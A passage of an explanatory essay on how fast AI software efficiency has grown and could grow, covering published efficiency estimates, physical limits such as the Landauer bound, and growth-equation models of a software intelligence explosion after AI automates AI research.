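The tests also differed greatly from how large AI companies run their models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one query at a time, while data centres process many together to keep their chips busy. They also left out long tasks that require tools, where small models can trail the leading ones by up to 45 percentage points. The 5.3-fold gain is therefore good evidence about small models answering short questions, but weaker evidence about how much research a gigawatt could support.

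### How researchers have measured the rate

Most estimates measure how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using a formula that related each model's performance to its size, amount of training text and date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports their finding that the compute needed for the same performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency rose almost threefold each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

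The formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If the companies with the most chips also had the best software, the estimate could include some of the effect of software in the effect of chips, or the reverse. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have made the estimate much too high or too low, and Ho now accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

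Whitfill and colleagues took another route in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model of the length of task an AI can complete has this form:

task length = constant × (training compute × efficiency)^γ

The estimate of γ comes from comparing larger and smaller models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same software, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. Given γ and the historical growth in task length, the formula implies software progress of about 3.5 times a year. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times, and the comparison rests on only two families.

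In the Epoch AI newsletter in 2026, Ho gave a broader estimate that covers all of training, including post-training, the later stages in which a model practises tasks and learns to follow instructions. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho weighed several studies, including two from 2025 with main estimates of 6 and 16 times a year, and describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy".

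Comparing the compute of models with similar ability can produce absurd results when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 240 million times. A comparison over a longer period is more believable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

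According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. They use this as a measure of software efficiency. But faster chips also cut training time, so the fall in training time matches the fall in compute only if the comparison corrects for chip speed.

Efficiency gains in inference have been measured less often. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025, partly because of cheaper chips and competition. To remove the effect of competition, the paper looks only at open-weight models, which any company can offer and which therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. After also adjusting for hardware costs, which fell by a factor of about 1.3 a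 year, it estimates that software improvements made inference about three times more efficient each year.

Rates varied widely around this average. The price of reaching the highest scores on a test of graduate-level science fell 31-fold a year, but the price of reaching the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. Meanwhile, the price of running the best available model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the best models grew larger and spent longer reasoning.

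### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates for pretraining leave out reasoning and the other gains from post-training, while Ho's estimate of ten times a year includes them. Estimates also depend on the test used. Patel and Han found a combined pretraining gain of only 1.57 times a year using small models and easy questions, but they expect tests of coding or problem-solving to give quite different numbers.

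The most important reason may be the size of the models. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the parts they tested give about the same gain at any scale, but that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing. In their experiments, both kinds of model follow a simple rule:

avoidable error = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly the error falls as compute rises, and it was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these values, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the factor by which the Transformer is more efficient, so the small difference in exponents has a large effect over many orders of magnitude of compute.

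Gundlach and colleagues extend the two curves to the scale of 2023 models, about 10^22 operations, and estimate that the switch to Transformers increased efficiency 352-fold at that scale. Multiplying this by 3.7 for a better balance of model size and training text, and by 2.6 for the other improvements they included, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. At the small scale of their experiments, the total gain is about 76-fold, or 1.5 times a year, even with generous allowances for better data. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the research as showing gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier.

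If this is right, much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries came from just two, whose benefits grew as companies trained with about four times as much compute each year. For a developer whose training runs stayed at 10^16 operations, software might have become only about 20 times as efficient over the period. By comparison, chips following Moore's law, the old rule that their performance doubles every two years, would have improved 32-fold in a decade.

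The rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year, because the advantage grows with scale, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. A developer could therefore report rapid progress over an old model while making none over last year's model.

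The evidence for this explanation is extrapolated from small experiments. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the measurements. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also did not run experiments on data. Ho thinks scale matters but doubts that it explains everything, because capabilities kept improving in a recent year when training compute grew little. Better data seem a more likely cause.

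Data could also explain how efficiency might grow by close to ten times a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. Ho finds it hard to attribute such a large gain to architecture, since both models are Transformers of broadly similar design. Meanwhile, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on data, including text generated by other models and practice tasks for post-training.

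Older measurements may also understate the present rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that on three of four measures, capabilities have improved two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier ones. Those measures combine the effects of software and added compute, so they don't show how much of the acceleration came from efficiency. They also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and companies can train on that feedback.

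### How long a 27,000-fold gain would take

On the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, 1% of the world's AI chips would need a gain of about 27,000 times to match all human brains. At a constant rate, the time this takes is:

years = log(27,000) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to reach 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, on Gundlach's research | Pretraining at small scale | 1.5 times | 25 |
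| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models | 1.57 times | 23 |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, models only | Accuracy per watt of small models | 1.8 times | 18 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.1 times | 14 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, on Gundlach's research | Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 11 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, on GPT-2 | Training time to match GPT-2 | 2.5 times | 11 |
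| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3 times | 9 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference | 3 times | 9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3.5 times | 8 |
| Ho (2026) | All of training | 10 times | 4½ |

Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year would put the time anywhere between 15 years and two and a half.

The figure of 27,000 refers to running minds, so the inference rate fits it better than the training rates do. That rate comes from less than two years of prices, during which companies were also spending more on training to make their models cheaper to run. A developer with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to keep that up for nine years.

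If replacing the chips raised operations per watt 1.3-fold a year, as in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, and software efficiency kept tripling each year, the same electricity would do 27,000 times as much work after about seven and a half years.

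## How far efficiency could rise before physical limits

Efficiency can't triple every year forever, because even the best possible software would need some computation to do a given task. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. The 27,000-fold gain that 1% of the world's chips would need is only about 4.4 orders of magnitude. Forethought presents the paper as a rough research note, and several steps in the estimate are guesses.

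### A lifetime of human learning

Forethought starts with the computation a human brain performs while it learns, which it puts at about 10^24 operations. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain leads to the same figure over roughly 30 years:

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

Forethought then compares this with the computation needed to train a leading AI model. It uses GPT-6, which did not exist yet, and assumes that GPT-6 would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2. Each new GPT had been about a hundred times the size of the last, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so two more hundredfold increases would bring the total to roughly 10^29.

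10^29 ÷ 10^24 = 10^5

If an operation in the model is worth as much as one in the brain, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation than the model, which shows that an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude is possible. Forethought adds four to ten orders for ways a machine could learn better than a brain, giving a total of 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

### What GPT-6 actually used

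OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's database of models, lists an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for its training, roughly a hundredth of what Forethought assumed. This is the highest figure in the database, although many of the newest leading models have no estimate. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI's margins of error range from a factor of 3 for the firmest estimates to a factor of 31 for the most speculative. Even a factor of 31 would raise GPT-6's figure only to about 3 × 10^28, still below Forethought's assumption.

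GPT-5 had already broken the old trend. Continuing it would have required about 10^27 operations, but OpenAI used less training compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that a larger run would have taken too long given the competition.

A run of 10^29 operations was also too large for any single data centre. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated the largest site's monthly capacity. At 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, 10^29 operations would take about two decades. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, but it would still need nearly two years.

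Anthropic's models used even less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) covers the company's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes post-training. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. He guesses that a still larger one, due to start training in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27.

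The next table repeats Forethought's sum with these figures.

| Model | Training operations | Gap to human learning | Total room, adding 4 to 10 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 as Forethought imagined it | 10^29 | 5 orders | 9 to 15 orders |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 3 orders | 7 to 13 orders |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | under 2 orders | under 6 to 12 orders |

The midpoint falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 10 for GPT-6 and to less than 9 for most of the Claude models. Part of the difference may be progress that developers have already made. If the real GPT-6 is as capable as the one Forethought imagined, OpenAI built it with a hundredth of the expected computation, and software is now two orders closer to its limit. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors,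 according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But if GPT-6 is less capable than Forethought imagined, matching the imagined model would take more computation, and the remaining gap is wider than the table shows.

It is also hard to say whether GPT-6 has learned as much as a human adult. It still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's researchers can finish, so it lacks something those researchers learned. But it has learned about far more subjects than any one person, and some of its training went into that breadth.

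The figure for the brain is even less certain. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second implies that a lifetime of learning takes between 10^22 and 10^26 operations. If the low end is right, training GPT-6 took nearly 100,000 times as much computation as a person's lifetime of learning. If the high end is right, it took about nine times as much, and training most of the 2026 Claude models took less than a person's learning does.

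### How much better than a brain a learner could be

The other four to ten orders of magnitude come from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Davidson and Houlden list reasons to think the brain is far from the best possible learner, and guess how much each could add to the efficiency of human learning.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
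|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning method | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

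Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high figures gives 14 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and Houlden cut to ten because 14 seemed extremely high and some items may count the same gain twice. Such overlap was also a concern for the language-model improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

The largest item depends on the rule, from the Chinchilla research, that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which Davidson and Houlden treat as its parameters. They count one piece of data per second over 30 years, or about 10^9 pieces, while the rule would require 2 × 10^15. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for them that a smaller model trained on more data could match the brain's performance with about 30,000 times less computation.

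However, that rule describes language models, and Davidson and Houlden accept that brains may follow a completely different one. Counting one piece of data per second is also arbitrary. A second of sight and sound could just as well count as thousands of pieces, which would make the brain look much less short of data.

The physical constraints are easier to identify than to measure. Signals cross the brain slowly, and each synapse adjusts using only nearby activity, whereas a computer can adjust every parameter in a model based on the model's overall error. But chips have other constraints, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory. Evolution also developed the brain's hardware and its way of learning together, while a developer improving only software must work with existing chips. Some of the brain's efficiency may therefore be impossible to copy onto those chips.

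Davidson and Houlden measure the remaining room for improvement from an AI system that can do all AI research, rather than from GPT-6. They assume that training this system takes 10^28 operations, four orders of magnitude more than human learning, and use a range of two to six orders to allow for uncertainty. Adding the four to ten orders from the list gives their total of 6 to 16. They say the result is partly guesswork, with "massive remaining uncertainty".

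The gap between AI and the brain is the only one based on a learner that exists. The middle estimate of that gap for GPT-6 is about a thousandfold, so the brain is evidence that training efficiency could rise by that much. Any gain beyond that depends on the list.

Even the thousandfold gain may be too high, because a newborn brain already benefits from hundreds of millions of years of selection for nervous systems that learn well. The lifetime figure leaves all of that out. A fair comparison might have to include some of it in the human total, which would shrink or reverse the gap.

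One reply is that evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. The human genome holds at most about 10^9 bits, far too few to set 10^14 synapses individually. It can specify a general layout, some instincts and a way of learning, so it is more like a model's architecture than a trained model. The figure for GPT-6 likewise leaves out the years of experiments researchers ran to find its architecture. This makes it fairer to compare one lifetime with one training run. But even a design that can be described briefly may take a lot of research to find, so although the brain shows that an efficient learner is possible, we can infer little from it about how hard one would be to discover.

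### From learning to running

All these estimates concern training, but the number of minds a gigawatt can support depends on how efficiently they run. Davidson and Houlden infer from the Chinchilla research that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model run two to four times as efficiently. If that relationship held over many orders of magnitude, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude in training efficiency would give a gain of 6 to 12 in running efficiency. Even six, a millionfold gain, would be more than enough for the 27,000-fold gain. But the bottom of their range, six orders of magnitude in training, might give only a thousandfold gain in running efficiency, which is too little.

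The brain is weaker evidence for gains in running efficiency than for gains in training efficiency. In their example, Davidson and Houlden assume that the automated researcher, once trained, already does as much per operation as a human expert. If so, the brain doesn't show that the same work could be done with less compute, and the whole gain has to come from exceeding the brain's efficiency.

They also use the four to ten orders of magnitude to describe how much more ability a fixed amount of training could produce. They do not claim that researchers could reach human ability with ten billion times less computation, and they think a basic calculator could never match a top expert. A developer near the limit might therefore have systems far more capable than people, but not anything like a trillion times as many of them.

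### The Landauer limit

Software determines how many operations a piece of thinking takes, and hardware determines how much energy each operation uses. Physics sets a well-understood limit on the energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it means resetting it to 0 whatever it was before, so that nobody can recover the old value from the bit. The least energy this can take is:

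energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy. T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins:

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second, and at the limit it would erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An eight-bit operation takes in two eight-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

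| System | Operations per joule | Possible gain before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A gigawatt of H100-equivalents | 1.9 × 10^12 | 16 million times |
| Chips in 2025, by Forethought's rough figure | 10^13 | 3 million times |
| Human brain, middle estimate | 5 × 10^13 | 600,000 times |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate that a gigawatt powers about 945,000 H100-equivalents. By either figure, chips could improve by six and a half to a little over seven orders of magnitude. A gigawatt of hardware at the limit would perform 3 × 10^28 operations per second, enough to match 30 trillion brains on the middle estimate without any improvement in software.

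Present ways of making chips can't get close to that. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that these methods allow about a 200-fold improvement, which would raise the middle estimate from 1.9 million brains per gigawatt to about 380 million. The remaining orders of magnitude would need a different technology. Because all these gains require new chips, Forethought counts them separately from the 12 orders of magnitude for software. Building more factories would multiply the number of gigawatts without changing how much thinking each one supports.

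The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy. But it would have to run slowly to save that energy, and with finite memory it would eventually have to erase some data, and erasing data is subject to the limit. Cooling the chips lowers the limit, but refrigeration also takes energy.

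These physical limits don't restrict how useful each operation can be. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same answer in a few operations. The Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is the same for both methods. A trillionfold gain from software would therefore be compatible with the limit, but that isn't evidence that such a gain is achievable.

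### Whether researchers could reach the limits

A gain of 12 orders of magnitude would be far larger than any in the history of AI. Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch AI finding that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell a hundredfold in three years, and they know of no measured gain that is much larger over any period. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain, which is just under three orders of magnitude, so developers would need more than four such gains in succession to reach 12. Even the gain that Ho and colleagues estimate for 2012 to 2023 is about 4.3 orders.

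A theoretical limit doesn't account for the difficulty of reaching it. Forethought expects that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does. Some improvements might also show up only in experiments too large for a developer with a fixed stock of chips to run. Davidson and Houlden think research could become much less productive while software is still far from its limits, but they also think it could stay about as productive as it is now until software is within a factor of ten of those limits.

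## How efficiency gains could speed up further gains

Once AI systems do all the research, its pace depends on the balance between their growing numbers and the growing difficulty of each improvement.

### The growth equation

Economists already had an equation for this balance. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

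Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ describes how well research can be divided among more researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. At 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.5.

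The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5, a team of the same size achieves only half the percentage growth once the software is four times as efficient.

With human researchers, L depends on hiring. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows what changes when AI does all the research. Labour then equals the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

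dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, C is constant, so the growth rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r = λ/β > 1. Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which is also above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the two values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the usual r is 1.2 and Ord's is 1.1.

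Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The team keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and at that rate every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. At the threshold, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so all doublings take the same time.

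The next table shows what happens for three values of λ if β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes four months. The numbers are only illustrative. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and about 15 doublings produce the 27,000-fold gain that 1% of the world's chips would need to match all human brains.

| λ | r | Length of tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for a 27,000-fold gain |
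|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 months | 30 months | 38 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 months | 40 months | 59 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.5 months | 56 months | 99 months |

Crossing the threshold makes only a moderate difference at first, but the gap then widens. Even with r at 0.8, where progress keeps slowing, a thousandfold gain arrives in under five years. With r at 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into five years, so the equation can't hold for that long.

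The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and r and λ together determine how sharply. Eth and Davidson give examples that ignore duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings produce a 32-fold gain in 300 days, even though each takes 35% longer than the last. With r at 3 and the same first doubling, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

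### Estimating r from human research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. If human research effort grows at a steady rate, Jones's equation implies that efficiency will eventually grow r times as fast, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives r.

Eth and Davidson make a rough estimate of this kind for algorithms in general. They cite a study in which the median algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year. Over a similar period, the numbers of American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 4, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

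They put more trust in an Epoch AI analysis of computer vision, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its middle estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of limits, and 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The highest value was 3.5, for programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true.

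Eth and Davidson think such figures miss the gains from post-training and from greater ability, either of which might double r, so they guess that r is now between 1 and 4. For a fixed stock of chips, they lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because growing computing power probably helped researchers find many of the past improvements. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on the same Epoch AI research and finds that the returns may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

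Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues report that the three central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The value for language models is the highest, and only its 90% interval (1.07 to 3.2) is entirely above 1. The other two intervals are 0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7.

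These estimates rest on little data. For each field, Ho and Whitfill had a single average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. Counting papers also misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for example, relies on connections that let information skip layers of a network, an idea inspired largely by computer vision. Adding all the vision papers to the count would not solve this, because most of them have nothing to do with language models.

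The separate exponents also look wrong. Chan and colleagues' averages across the three fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope the ratio between the exponents is still roughly right.

The speed of an explosion depends on λ as well as the ratio r. Using the exponents above and a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, and that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 37 months.

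Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that avoids counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. On the logarithmic scale that the calculation requires, those growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two-thirds of the weight, because it takes up about two-thirds of research spending. With these figures:

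r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is slightly below the threshold. It leaves out the academic research that OpenAI learned from, and including that research would raise r, since academic effort probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's. But the estimate also describes a company whose computing power was growing fast. If the stock of chips for experiments were fixed, Ho and Whitfill would divide r by three, which would put all their estimates below 1.

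Another problem is that economists built the equation for economies whose research workforce and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while a workforce of AI systems could grow a thousandfold. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that an infinitely large team would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill think more statistical studies of the existing data would teach us little. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software.

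### A simulation of the first year

Davidson and Houlden used the same equation, with an added allowance for experimental compute, to forecast how much progress AI could make after full automation. Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The number of chips then stays fixed. The result depends mainly on three inputs:

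| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement | 6 orders of magnitude | 11 orders | 16 orders |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour, because researchers get in each other's way and have to share the same chips for experiments. Five AI researchers surveyed guessed that such a workforce would speed up AI progress by between 2 and 20 times, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they convert this average to a tenfold speed-up in software. Other methods gave estimates of 5 to 28 times for systems of roughly this ability. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8 to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easier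 improvements.

Their value of r comes from adjusting Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision:

| Reason for adjustment | r after adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't develop methods for ever larger systems | 1.7 |
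| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are judgements, and the final value is close enough to 1 for a small change to matter. The second row, for example, doubles r as a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead would give a final r of about 1.0, at which progress would neither speed up nor slow down.

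In the simulation, r also falls steadily as software improves, and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to that limit. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress therefore accelerates for a little under two orders of magnitude, or about a 70-fold gain in training efficiency, and then slows.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing different combinations of inputs from their ranges. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years' worth in that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, in which the effective compute used in training grew about tenfold. Three years is therefore a thousandfold gain, and a 27,000-fold gain is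 about 4.4 years, though some of that gain could make AIs more capable rather than more numerous.

The one-year results depend heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up. Suppose software progress jumped to a new pace and stayed there, with no feedback. Since software accounts for half of normal progress, a sixfold jump would produce three years of progress in one year, and a 20-fold jump would produce ten. Davidson and Houlden treat every doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which implies about a 60% chance of at least a sixfold jump and a 17% chance of at least a 20-fold jump. The full simulation produces almost the same probabilities. Over a year, the runs in which feedback speeds up progress and the runs in which progress fades roughly cancel out.

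Feedback matters more over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years of progress within four months, about twice the chance from the initial jump alone.

Critics have objected that a formal model with many simulated runs makes guesses look more precise than they are. One such guess is that software could learn 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficiently than the human brain. When Davidson raised the top of that range to 16, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. Davidson replies that when a model's inputs are explicit, other people can change them and see how the results change. The paper calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and adds that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". The model is more useful for showing which guesses affect the results most than for the percentages it produces.

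### More labour or more intelligence

In the basic version of these models, A measures efficiency, so the amount of machine labour explodes. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

Davidson and Houlden try to account for gains in ability by converting them into an equivalent number of copies. If an improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as a doubling of software. The conversion rate they use is uncertain. Ord regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more than becoming more efficient.

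Modelling intelligence directly is difficult because it has no agreed scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on a player's odds of winning, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially. Whether progress in intelligence counts as accelerating can likewise depend on the units used.

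### Why generation time matters

If r stays above 1, A reaches infinity by a definite date in the equation. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to happen, since A would hit some limit first. The equation could still describe much of the rise, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of a disease.

Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. One example is:

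dA/dt = A log A

This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes more as the total grows, because they learn a little from each other's work. If A starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 20 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it remains finite at every date. Such cases are rare in continuous equations, but Ord argues that they become normal once a model includes the time each improvement takes.

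Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to find the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test an improved system before that system can contribute to research. Ord calls the time needed for one such round the generation time. If this time has a minimum, however short, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount to A, so A can't reach infinity by then.

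To reach infinity, the generations would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a limited time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

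2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years, computers would be infinitely fast. If the generations instead lasted one year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, they would also shrink towards zero. But their total length would grow without limit, so there would be no date by which infinitely many had happened.

The size of each improvement has little effect on whether A reaches infinity. If infinitely many generations fit into four years, A gets there even if each one adds only the same small amount, but it stays finite after any finite number of generations, even if each one multiplies it by a trillion.

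Most of the models use doubling times, which can fall even when new systems don't arrive any faster. Suppose a new system arrives every six months, and efficiency rises twofold in the first generation, fourfold in the second and 16-fold in the third. The doubling time falls from six months to three months and then to six weeks, but the generation time stays at six months.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

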